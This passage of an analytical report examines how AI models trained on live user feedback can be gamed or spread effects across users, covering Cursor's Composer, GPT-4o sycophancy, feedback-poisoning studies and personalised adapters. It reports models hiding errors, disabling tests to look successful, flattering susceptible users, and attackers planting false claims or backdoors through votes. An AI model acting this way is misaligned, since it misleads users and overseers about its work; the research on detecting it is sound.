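But Cursor's two examples give the argument only limited support. The programmers who received broken tool calls presumably noticed that their tasks had failed, but the training software discarded those examples, so their reactions could not lower the score. Jackson and colleagues say they found the problem with clarifying questions through monitoring, which can also expose cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover file, and Cursor caught this with automated monitoring tools.

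The GPT-4o episode gives mixed support. User feedback helped expose the sycophancy within days of the full release, but users in the A/B test had seemed to like the same model, and thumbs ratings had probably helped produce the behaviour. People can object to a model's general character after seeing many of its answers, even if they approve of most of them individually.

Harms that users don't notice are the largest gap in the argument. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before saving it to the project. A security flaw can go unnoticed in working code for months, and until someone finds it, the edit counts as one the user kept. In the simulated booking tests, the model likewise gained by hiding errors that users had no way to see.

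Late discovery also weakens the signal. If a programmer took 30 days to find a flaw, Cursor could release 144 versions of Composer in that time, at one every five hours, so the complaint would be about code from a much older model. Developers can reduce this problem by testing for hidden faults themselves, as Cursor does when it rewards correct code in simulations. Those rewards don't depend on users noticing faults.

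The condition about capturing what users want also does not account for changes in what they want. If a programmer who once cared about understanding every line comes to want only code that runs, a reward that tracks her wishes perfectly will change with them. The colleague who has to maintain the code might not consider the resulting model better.

### Models for particular organisations

Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for organisations or types of work whose code differs from the general pattern. This would be partial pooling if the versions kept some shared weights. This specialisation could make the agent more useful, for example by teaching it a company's conventions. But each version would also learn mainly from one group's reactions, which depend partly on how carefully that group checks its code.

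Suppose a program fails an automated test. Composer can attempt a proper repair, which users keep 80% of the time, or it can switch off the test so that the program appears to work. Users keep this shortcut unless they check the edit, so it scores better than the repair only when they check fewer than 20% of edits.

If users across all organisations check 60% of the time on average, they keep the shortcut only 40% of the time, and a pooled model learns to make the repair. Users at a company that checks 10% of the time keep the shortcut 90% of the time, so a version trained on that company's feedback learns to switch off tests. A pooled model could learn to do this for that company alone if it recognised the company's code, much as the simulated models singled out susceptible users.

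An organisation can also cross the threshold. A company might start by checking 30% of edits. Its version of Composer would learn to make proper repairs, because the company would keep the shortcut only 70% of the time. After months of good repairs, the programmers might relax and check only 15%. They would then keep the shortcut 85% of the time, so later updates could start to favour it. Their trust would have made the shortcut worth taking, even though no update had rewarded Composer for making them less careful.

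## How one user's feedback changes answers for everyone

If a company has its own version of Composer and stops checking the edits, most of the consequences stay inside that company. If it shares a pooled model with other companies, its careless approvals also change the code those companies receive. This is spillover, a change in the model's behaviour towards some users caused by training on its interactions with others.

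The spillover from one user's feedback to other users' answers is also the reason to pool feedback. Once one programmer has rejected a suggested call to a function that no longer exists, other programmers shouldn't have to reject the same suggestion.

### A calculation with two users

Suppose a model gives each request a score for how short the answer should be. It multiplies each feature of the request by a weight and adds up the results:

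score(x) = w · x,

where x is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the products.

There are three features. The first is 1 for a cooking question and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for a tax question and 0 otherwise. The third is 1 if the user is in a hurry, −1 if the user has plenty of time, and 0 if the request doesn't mention time.

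Ana asks for a recipe in a hurry, so her features are (1, 0, 1). The model's score is 0.5, but her feedback implies that 0.9 would have been right, an error of 0.4. The standard training step for squared error changes the weights by

Δw = η × error × x_Ana,

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.5, the step adds 0.2 × (1, 0, 1) to the weights, which raises Ana's score to 0.9. Tom has given no feedback, but his score changes by

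Δw · x_Tom = 0.2 × (x_Ana · x_Tom).

| Tom's request | Features | Dot product with Ana's | Change in Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, in a hurry | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | +0.4 |
| Recipe, no mention of time | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | +0.2 |
| Tax, in a hurry | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | +0.2 |
| Tax, no mention of time | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Tax, plenty of time | (0, 1, −1) | −1 | −0.2 |

If Tom also wants a quick recipe, he gets the full benefit of Ana's correction. If he doesn't mention time, the change helps him only if he likes short recipes, and it harms him if he is learning to cook and needs each step explained. The dot product gives the size and direction of the change, but whether Tom is better off depends on what he wants.

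A correction about dinner can also change answers to tax questions. A shorter tax answer might leave out a warning about a deadline. The correction leaves the other answer unchanged only when the model uses no features that the two requests share, or when the effects of those shared features cancel out.

A language model has no such list of features, but for a small training step, roughly the same formula holds if we replace each list with a gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each weight changed. Two requests can have similar gradients even if they look unrelated to a developer. If Ana and Tom have private adapters, they share no trainable weights, so the product is zero.

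When feedback is pooled, changing one user can also affect other users. Suppose months of pasta suggestions have left Ana accepting pasta out of habit. Each time she accepts, the score for pasta rises for Tom too, although he has no such habit. If Tom then gets pasta suggestions often enough to form the habit, his acceptances raise the score further for both of them. This is an inference from the calculation, and none of the language model experiments described here tracked such an effect from one person to another.

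### Planting false claims with ordinary feedback

A user could also cause spillover deliberately. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) showed in *FDI* that when a coding assistant learns from feedback, a malicious user could change the suggestions other people receive. One of their test systems kept training its model on feedback, and a small number of malicious examples made it suggest vulnerable code.

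*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested a more restricted attacker, who has an ordinary account and can choose prompts and vote on answers, but the model writes every answer. The researchers mixed the hostile votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and trained the model on both. They mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and KTO, the same training method as in the targeting experiments. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them hostile.

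The researchers first measured an upper bound by putting false claims directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions.

The results for ordinary users were lower and much less even:

| What the attacker tried to plant | Multiple-choice tests | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
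| Facts about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack (5% before) | No effect with the standard training set |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% without hostile votes) | No effect with the standard training set |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The test questions contained none of the attacker's text, so the changes in the model's answers came from its weights. Its general ability barely changed. After the attack with the invented animal, it still scored around 60% on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects. A developer who checked only a general benchmark would have had no reason to hold back the new model.

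People usually ask chatbots open questions, so the last column matters most. The false facts appeared there only when the researchers used 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, and then in 16% of answers. Choosing a false statement from a list is much easier than producing it unprompted. Insecure code did appear in open answers, probably because the model could already write it and the attack only had to make it more likely. The attack therefore looks more dangerous for a coding assistant than for a chatbot that answers factual questions.

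The training method may matter too. Hillel and colleagues report rates of 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open answers with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They call these effects comparable to those with KTO, but the DPO effects are far smaller. The researchers also could not test the private safeguards of commercial services.

### Do other users dilute the attack?

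The attacker in the standard test supplied a tenth of the training data, a larger share than any one person supplies of the feedback to a large chatbot. We might expect feedback from millions of honest users to outweigh that of one hostile person.

To test this, Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of hostile and ordinary feedback. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 1%, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice tests. They conclude that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. They suggest this is because ordinary feedback is "largely orthogonal" to the attack, meaning that the dot products are close to zero.

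In the example with Ana and Tom, this would mean that votes about recipes can't correct a false claim about an invented animal. Only votes on similar questions can. Suppose h hostile votes push the model's score for a claim towards 1, and c honest votes on the same question push it towards 0. If training repeats until the squared error is as small as possible, the score settles at

h / (h + c).

With 100 hostile votes and no honest ones on that question, the score is 1, however many people vote on other questions. With 100 honest votes it is 0.5, and with 9,900 it is 0.01. The score therefore depends on the hostile share of feedback on similar questions. Many honest users would vote against a false claim about how long to boil pasta, but there might be none to vote against one about an obscure company. Honest users also can't vote against a claim until the model starts making it.

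Dilution also depends on how the developer combines votes. Suppose each training step averages 100 examples. If the number of users doubles, the developer takes twice as many steps, and each hostile vote still makes up a hundredth of one step. If the developer instead averages all the feedback from a cycle into a single step, doubling the number of users halves the weight of each vote. Composer's large batches may bring it closer to the second case. But developers often raise the learning rate for larger batches, which would undo some of the dilution.

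In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied a different attack, where the attacker can edit training data directly. They found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. About 250 were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred were not enough. The behaviour appeared only after a particular phrase, so the clean text probably contained little that could counteract it. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour.

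These results weaken the argument from dilution, but they don't show that 100 votes could change a major product. The 1% test still had one hostile vote for every hundred ordinary ones. A hundred hostile votes among a hundred million would be a share 10,000 times smaller.

### One group's taste as everyone's default

Spillover can cause trouble even when nobody intends harm. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a verbal habit that spread through several OpenAI models. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI rewarded its models in training for answering in that style when a user had selected it. The reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

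Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other answers. But when OpenAI compared samples from training with and without the Nerdy instructions, mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 3% to 9%, the rate without them might triple from 0.04% to 0.12%.

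OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never offered it, yet mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. One likely cause is that OpenAI reused the models' own answers as training examples, and a search of GPT-5.5's training data found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The episode is good evidence, from a widely used product, that a reward confined to one group's conversations can change the answers everyone else gets. It isn't a case of live updating, though, because the reward came from OpenAI's own training and not from live votes.

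With live feedback, a group can also gain influence by voting more often. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users love emojis and each vote on 30 answers a month. The other 900 prefer plain text and each vote on one. The emoji fans are 10% of the users but cast 3,000 of the 3,900 votes, or 77%. A pooled model that doesn't distinguish between the groups would learn to use emojis with everyone.

### Limiting how far a lesson applies

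One remedy is to decide how widely each piece of feedback should apply before training on it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a language model split each user's reply into separate points and sort them into three groups:

- **Fixes** are things that any correct answer to the request needs, such as a factual correction or the length the user asked for.
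- **Refinements** are acceptable choices that a correct answer could do without, such as explaining something with a kitchen analogy.
- **Other points** give no reliable lesson about the original request, such as asking for an unrelated poem.

In feedback from real conversations, fewer than a fifth of the points were fixes. By this standard, the rest shouldn't change the model's default behaviour.

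The method trains two adapters on top of the same frozen model. The first learns from the fixes and writes a default answer. The second learns from the refinements. It reads the request and the default answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or gives instructions for improving it.

Li and colleagues tested this on MemoryBench, where simulated users give feedback and the researchers then score the model on new tasks. They compared it with a version of the self-distillation method that learns from the whole reply at once:

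| Model | Before training | Self-distillation on whole replies | Separate fixes and refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.17 | 49.56 | 55.85 |
| Ministral3-14B | 49.81 | 48.69 | 53.22 |

When the researchers sent fixes and refinements through one adapter, the second model's score fell from 53.22 to 51.05. Learning when to do nothing mattered even more on a separate test of following instructions, after training on real feedback. The full method scored 69.7%, but only 57.6% without examples in which the second adapter should leave the answer alone. That is below the untrained model's 65.9%, because an adapter that has seen only cases that need changes applies refinements where they don't belong.

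Real feedback produced smaller gains on new requests from real users, where the model's win rate against the original answers rose by only about one percentage point. About 38% of the points made in the real feedback gave no reliable lesson, compared with about 26% in the simulated feedback.

This method limits each lesson to similar tasks, but not to the user who taught it. If Ana likes kitchen analogies, the second adapter could still learn to add one when Tom asks a similar question. Sorting may also fail to stop a planted falsehood, because a confident but false correction looks like a fix, and the method would then build it into the default answer. Li and colleagues did not test either case.

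### Sharing notes instead of weights

Assistants can also share what they learn as text, without changing any weights. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system, ShareMem, in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Each user's assistant keeps that person's preferences private but adds general procedures to a shared pool. A shared procedure might be to check for allergies before suggesting a dish. An assistant following it then looks up the allergies in its own user's notes.

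In a web-navigation test, sharing notes across users raised the rate of successful steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model, over using only each user's own notes. The benefit shrank as the user's own notes covered more of the tasks. For one model, it was 4.1 points when users had no notes on the website, 1.3 points when their notes covered about half the tasks, and slightly negative when they covered nearly all. Sharing also spread errors between users. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with the assistants' own attempts, which included mistakes, the success rate fell by 5.9 points with sharing and 1.5 points without it.

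Hu and colleagues also tried a version that let assistants see other users' preferences. They labelled each preference with its owner and instructed the assistants not to let other people's preferences override their own user's. Some assistants used other people's preferences anyway. Using a language model as the judge, the researchers confirmed this in 235 of 6,809 failed tasks where the assistant had seen such preferences (3.45%) in a test of everyday services such as deliveries. In a coding test, they confirmed it in 166 of 4,904 such failures (3.38%), with a rate of 10.69% for one model, Gemma. As a remedy, the researchers let each assistant retrieve only its own user's preferences.

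In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem unintentional cross-user contamination. It is easier to prevent in text than in weights, because each note can have an owner and a pooled weight has none. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which any of three measures stopped an assistant from retrieving another user's notes: storing users' notes separately, filtering them by owner, or checking the owner after retrieval.

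### Comparing the safeguards

A developer who wants the benefits of pooling could limit each user's influence, limit where each lesson applies, or test the new model on people whose feedback wasn't used to train it. The comparison below is inferred from the calculations and experiments above, because none of these studies tested all three against the same problem.

| Safeguard | Against a planted claim | Against one group's taste | Main gap |
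|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each user's influence | Helps if the attacker has few accounts | Stops frequent voters from dominating | One person can open many accounts |
| Limit on where a lesson applies | May mistake a false correction for a fix | Keeps optional preferences out of the default answer | Users with similar requests can still affect one another |
| Test on users who gave no feedback | Likely to miss a claim that few people ask about | Can detect a broad change | Finds the problem only after training |

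In the emoji example, a cap of three votes a month would reduce the fans' votes from 3,000 to 300, and their share of all votes from 77% to 25%. Giving each user equal weight would reduce that share to 10%, the fans' share of the users. But if 100 hostile votes are enough to plant a claim, an attacker with 34 accounts could still do it under the cap. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who creates accounts for this purpose, and they found existing defences ineffective.

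The developer could instead cap how much each user can change the weights. In the linear example, if one user's contribution to Δw has a length of at most k, it can change Tom's score by no more than k times the length of his feature list. The developer would have to cap the total over time as well as each update. Composer's cycle allows 144 updates a month, so a limit of 0.001 per update would still permit a total change of 0.144 in a month.

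To test for spillover directly, the developer could choose some users at random, leave their feedback out of training and run an A/B test of the new model on them. Any difference between the two groups must come from other people's feedback. OpenAI's comparison looked for goblins in samples without the Nerdy instructions, and this test would extend it to real users. The developer would have to ask these users what they think of the answers, because many of them would rarely vote, and would also have to keep their replies out of later training.

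Such a test can detect broad changes, like a rise in emojis, but it would probably miss a planted claim. If one question in a million concerns the claim, and 100,000 people each ask ten questions during the test, we would expect only one of those questions to reveal it. The developer could search more efficiently by looking at the feedback that went into the update, especially where many votes push the same way on a subject few other users ask about. It could then ask the old and new models similar questions.

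## Partial pooling in health apps and shared adapter generators

A pooled model can treat Ana in ways that suit other people, while her own adapter can learn only from her. Partial pooling is a compromise that relies on other people's data until the model has enough of hers. Researchers who design health apps have compared all three approaches for apps that decide when to send someone a prompt. The models they tested are far smaller than language models, and nearly all the comparisons used simulated users.

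### How much to borrow from other people

Suppose an app suggests short walks to Ana and records how many more steps than usual she takes in the next half hour. Across all users, the average is 100 extra steps. Ana's true average may differ, so the app has to estimate it.

Her own records are noisy, because rain or a meeting can matter more than the suggestion. Say that single records vary around her true average with a standard deviation of 500 steps, while people's true averages vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 100. A good estimate is then a weighted mean:

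estimate = w × (Ana's own average) + (1 − w) × (group average),

where n is the number of records from Ana and

w = n / (n + 500²/100²) = n / (n + 25).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls Ana's average towards the group's. If her own average is 20 extra steps, the results are:

| Records from Ana | Weight on her own average | Estimate | Typical error, her average alone | Typical error, group average alone | Typical error, weighted mean |
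|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 87 | 224 | 100 | 91 |
| 100 | 80% | 36 | 50 | 100 | 45 |

(The errors are root mean squares for a population like this one, and they assume that the app knows the group average exactly.)

With 5 records, the group's average is more accurate than Ana's own. The two are equally accurate at 25 records, and at 100 hers is twice as accurate. The weighted mean is more accurate than either in every case.

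The weight also determines how strongly changes in other people affect Ana's estimate. If everyone else tires of the suggestions and the group average falls from 100 to 40, her estimate falls by 50 steps when the app has 5 records and by 12 when it has 100, even though nothing about her has changed.

### Learning how much to pool

A real app doesn't know these two standard deviations in advance. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, describe an algorithm that estimates them as it runs. It gives each user a set of weights made of two parts:

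user's weights = shared weights + personal deviation.

At each update, the algorithm uses everyone's data to estimate how much the personal deviations vary. Each user's estimate moves close to the pooled one if they vary little, and close to the estimate from that user's data alone if they vary a lot. The algorithm then draws one set of weights at random from those the data make plausible and takes the action that looks best under those weights, so it experiments more when the weights are more uncertain.

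Tomkins and colleagues tested it on simulated users based on HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. They ran 50 trials with 32 users each. The app could send either a suggestion for a three-minute activity or a message about a 30-second break from sitting. In one version, the users belonged to two hidden groups. The activity suggestion was the better choice in 75% of situations for group A and 25% for group B.

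| Learner | Activity suggestions to group A | Activity suggestions to group B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 75% | 25% |
| Pooled | 49% | 46% |
| Separate | 65% | 49% |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% |

The pooled learner barely distinguished between the groups. Separate learners served group A best but kept sending group B too many activity suggestions. IntelligentPooling produced the largest difference between the groups.

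IntelligentPooling's regret, the reward it lost by choosing the worse message, was 26% lower than that of a state-of-the-art competing method. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (2020), that this figure is an average across all the simulated populations. When the simulated users all responded alike, full pooling worked very well, and IntelligentPooling roughly matched it.

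The researchers also ran the algorithm for ten people with high blood pressure in a 90-day trial of a newer version of HeartSteps. The app had up to five chances a day to send each person a suggestion, or 450 per person over the trial, but it could use only about 23% of them. Three months of daily use therefore produced only about 100 usable decisions per person, which corresponds to the second row of the shrinkage table.

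When Tomkins and colleagues applied the other two methods to the data from this trial, the separate learner's estimates hardly moved from their starting values. IntelligentPooling learned faster and still reached different estimates for different people. Participants walked more after a suggestion than when the app sent nothing (roughly 87 steps against 38), but the algorithm chose when to send suggestions, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of the suggestions. The researchers present the trial as a feasibility test and don't claim it improved anyone's health.

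### When full pooling wins

Oralytics is an app that sends people messages to improve their toothbrushing. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, compared possible algorithms for it before a planned trial of about 70 people. In their simulations, each learner served 1, 4 or all 72 users. These are the results for the simpler of their two reward models, in a setting where people responded differently to messages:

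| Users sharing a learner | Average brushing time (seconds) | Brushing time of the user at the 25th percentile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 65.6 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 68.0 |
| 72 | 101.3 | 69.8 |

Pooling data across larger groups of users worked better in all four simulated settings. It also helped people who brushed less than most. Each user provided only 140 decisions over ten weeks, and the noise in so little data did more harm than ignoring the differences between users.

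The result may not apply widely. The brushing records used to build the simulation came from 32 people who had received no messages, so the researchers had to guess how messages would affect them. They also formed the groups of four by joining date, not by similarity, so the test provides little evidence about sharing data among similar people. Trella and colleagues expect separate learners to perform better when people differ more and provide more data.

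### Prompts that wear people out

These apps are meant to change their users. If Ana gets into the habit of walking after lunch, the app has worked. But its prompts can also have lasting effects that nobody wants, such as making her ignore her phone.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Group-driven Reinforcement Learning for Personalized mHealth Intervention*, ran a simulation in which each prompt affected the user's later behaviour. They based 50 simulated users on HeartSteps and assigned each user one of five hidden types. They compared a single pooled learner, a separate learner for each user, and a learner for each group of users with similar records.

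They also varied the discount factor, which sets the credit horizon. At 0, a learner counts only the immediate reward. At 0.95, each later reward counts for 95% as much as the one before it. With 42 records per user, the average rewards in steps were:

| Learner | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1,269 | 1,266 |
| Separate | 1,255 | 1,349 |
| Three groups | 1,279 | 1,539 |
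| Seven groups | 1,290 | 1,501 |

The longer horizon helped every learner except the pooled one, which had to fit a single policy to very different people.

The learner's horizon matters under the published settings. For one type of user, a message sent when the user is well rested immediately adds an average of 120 steps. It also raises a variable that acts like fatigue, which lowers the step count by 180 at the next decision, 117 at the one after, and about 514 in total if no more messages follow. A learner with a discount factor of 0 counts only the 120 steps gained.

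Under these settings, an app that never sent a message would average 1,546 steps, slightly more than the best learner in the table. Zhu and colleagues did not include such an app in their comparison. The learners with longer horizons probably gained mostly by sending fewer messages, while those that counted only immediate rewards did worse than sending nothing. Real prompts may be much less tiring than the simulated ones, but the example shows that a learner can harm users when its horizon is too short to count delayed effects.

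To deal with fatigue, HeartSteps sends no suggestion to someone who is already active or has recently received a notification. Its model also includes a "dosage" feature, which rises with the number of recent suggestions, so the algorithm can learn that another one would help less.

Tomkins and colleagues also extended the algorithm to let responses change over time, and tested it on simulated users who began to respond badly to suggestions in their seventh week. In the tenth week, the algorithm sent suggestions at 30% of decisions to the first people to join and at 6% to the last. Separate learners sent them at 76% and 59%, respectively. Here spillover helped, because the algorithm learned from the first users' fatigue and sent later users fewer suggestions. But the simulated fatigue depended on how long people had been in the trial, not on how many messages they had received, so no policy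 could have prevented it.

These features let the app detect that Ana responds less than she used to. But IntelligentPooling chooses the action with the best expected result over the next half hour, so it doesn't count that decline against the message that caused it. Trella and colleagues note that another HeartSteps algorithm does adjust for an action's longer-term effects.

For Oralytics, Trella and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0, although they recognised that a message today may make someone less receptive tomorrow. They argued that 140 noisy decisions per person were too few to estimate such delayed effects, and that bad estimates could make the app learn less. They also planned to keep the chance of sending a message between 35% and 75% so that they could analyse the messages' effects afterwards. Even a user who had stopped responding would therefore receive about 49 messages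 on average over the ten weeks. These plans predate the trial, and the final algorithm may have differed.

None of these measures would detect a user's growing dependence on the suggestions. Suppose Ana at first walks 300 steps in half an hour without a suggestion and 350 with one. Months later she has started waiting for suggestions, and walks 150 steps without one and 300 with one. The apparent benefit of a suggestion has risen from 50 steps to 150, so the app sends more of them, although she now walks less in both cases. The app could detect this by comparing how much she walks without a suggestion to how much she did at the start.

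### Shared networks that produce adapters

The shortage of personal data is worse for language models, because even a small adapter can have millions of weights. Several systems from 2026 therefore learn most of the adapter from many people and keep only a small part specific to each user.

Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The hypernetwork is the same for everyone, and the system also stores an 8.7-megabyte state for each user. When new interactions arrive, it works as follows:

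1. The software checks how well the current adapter predicts the user's new responses, compared with the model without the adapter. It updates the adapter only when enough evidence has built up that the adapter is doing badly.
2. The hypernetwork combines the new interactions with the old state to produce a new state.
3. It turns the new state into a LoRA adapter in a single pass, without any training on that user.

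To train the hypernetwork, Xie and colleagues had it make adapters from many people's histories and adjusted it until those adapters predicted the same people's recorded responses. They then compared it with OPPU, which trains a separate adapter for each user, and with a single pooled adapter:

| Method | Average accuracy on three classification tasks | Accuracy for users unlike those in training |
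|---|---|---|
| WASP | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| OPPU | 64.8% | 59.6% |
| Pooled adapter | 60.9% | 60.5% |

For writing tasks, the three methods performed about equally well. Updating the shared network also took much less computation. For a history of 20,000 tokens, retraining an OPPU adapter took over 100 times as much.

LatentPersonal, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, has a simpler design. Ordinary LoRA adds the product BA to a weight matrix. LatentPersonal places a short list of numbers z, one list per user, between the two thin matrices:

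change in weights = B × diag(z) × A = z₁b₁a₁ + z₂b₂a₂ + …,

where diag(z) is a matrix with the numbers in z along its diagonal, b₁ is the first column of B and a₁ is the first row of A. Each product such as b₁a₁ is a direction in which the model can change. Everyone shares the directions, and z sets how far the model moves along each for a particular user. For example, if one direction made answers shorter and another made them more cheerful, Ana could have a high value for the first and Tom for the second.

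A small encoder computes z from a few examples of what the user wants. Training penalises the encoder for storing unnecessary information about those examples in z, which should keep out the details of any single conversation.

The system was most useful when there was little data. On a test of personalised conversation, given one example from a user, it scored 5.95 for how well the content of its answers suited that user, compared with 5.57 for an ordinary adapter trained on the same example. With eight examples, the system scored 6.24 and the adapter 6.26. In the shrinkage calculation, too, borrowing from others helps less as personal data accumulates. Performance fell when the researchers swapped in another user's z, so z had captured something about the individual.

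Sui and colleagues found that separately trained adapters have much in common, and asked whether users need private ones. Their system, LINEUP, keeps a shared bank of small weight changes. It uses a user's history to select the changes likely to be relevant, and the current question to decide how to combine them. It then trains only eight numbers per user to correct the result, while each OPPU adapter in the comparison had 4.19 million weights. LINEUP did best on all 12 measures across six tasks, and its error in predicting product ratings was 11.4% lower than that of the best competing method.

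Private adapters may be unnecessary for tasks such as film tagging, where much of the useful adjustment depends on the question. In film tagging, differences between one user's questions accounted for 82.7% of the variation in how much the shared directions helped. Although LINEUP trains only eight numbers for each user, it also uses the person's history to select the shared changes, so it still depends on personal data. These tasks also have recorded right answers, so the results may not carry over to months of open-ended conversation.

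The personal part can still matter a lot. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each user a learned prefix, a short set of vectors placed before the prompt, and train a shared adapter to use it. Removing the personal prefix lowered accuracy on film tags from 75.1% to 65.7%, while removing the shared adapter lowered it to 70.2%.

### What a shared generator could learn about influence

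These systems were designed to fit people's preferences, and nobody appears to have tested whether the systems would learn to change those preferences. The rest of this analysis is therefore inference.

As with OPPU, training a shared network on fixed records doesn't reward it for changing users. This remains true when WASP reads Ana's new messages, as long as the hypernetwork stays fixed. Her adapter may reinforce a habit and then adapt to it, but no training step rewards the hypernetwork for causing the habit.

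The situation changes if the developer retrains the shared network on what people do after using its adapters. As with other live updates, training it only to fit people's latest choices would not reward adapters for forming people's habits. But training it on their total approval over the following weeks, or selecting versions by that total, could reward adapters that make people easier to please.

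A shared network could learn from thousands of people that flattery works, which Ana's own adapter might take years to learn. The network would then only need to detect that she resembles those people.

Recognising her might take very little data. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and ask for reassurance in half of their messages, while everyone else does so in 5%. If Ana asks for reassurance in her first message, the probability that she is susceptible rises from 2% to 17%. If she asks again in her second, it rises to 67%, assuming that messages are independent for each kind of user. In the four-session flattery example, flattery increases the expected reward once this probability is above 31%. The shared network could therefore give her a flattering adapter after two messages, before she had rewarded any flattery herself.

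Compressing the personal part might prevent some of this. Flattering only the susceptible 2% raises average approval by 0.005 per user over four sessions, which may be too small a gain for the network to use one of its few shared directions on it. LatentPersonal's penalty would also make its encoder less likely to store a trait that so rarely helps. But if many people like a moderately warm assistant, the network will probably learn a direction for warmth, and it could flatter susceptible users by giving them an extreme value on that direction, without needing a separate one for flattery. A developer could limit this by capping each number in z.

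Sharing also makes some problems easier to find and fix. A developer could test what each of a few dozen shared directions does and remove a harmful one for everybody, instead of looking for flattery in a million separate adapters. This would be harder if the same direction produced both flattery and ordinary friendliness, because removing it would also take away the friendliness, which many users value.

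Retraining the shared network on Ana's replies also brings back spillover, because those replies can then affect the adapters the network makes for Tom, even after Ana has deleted her own state.
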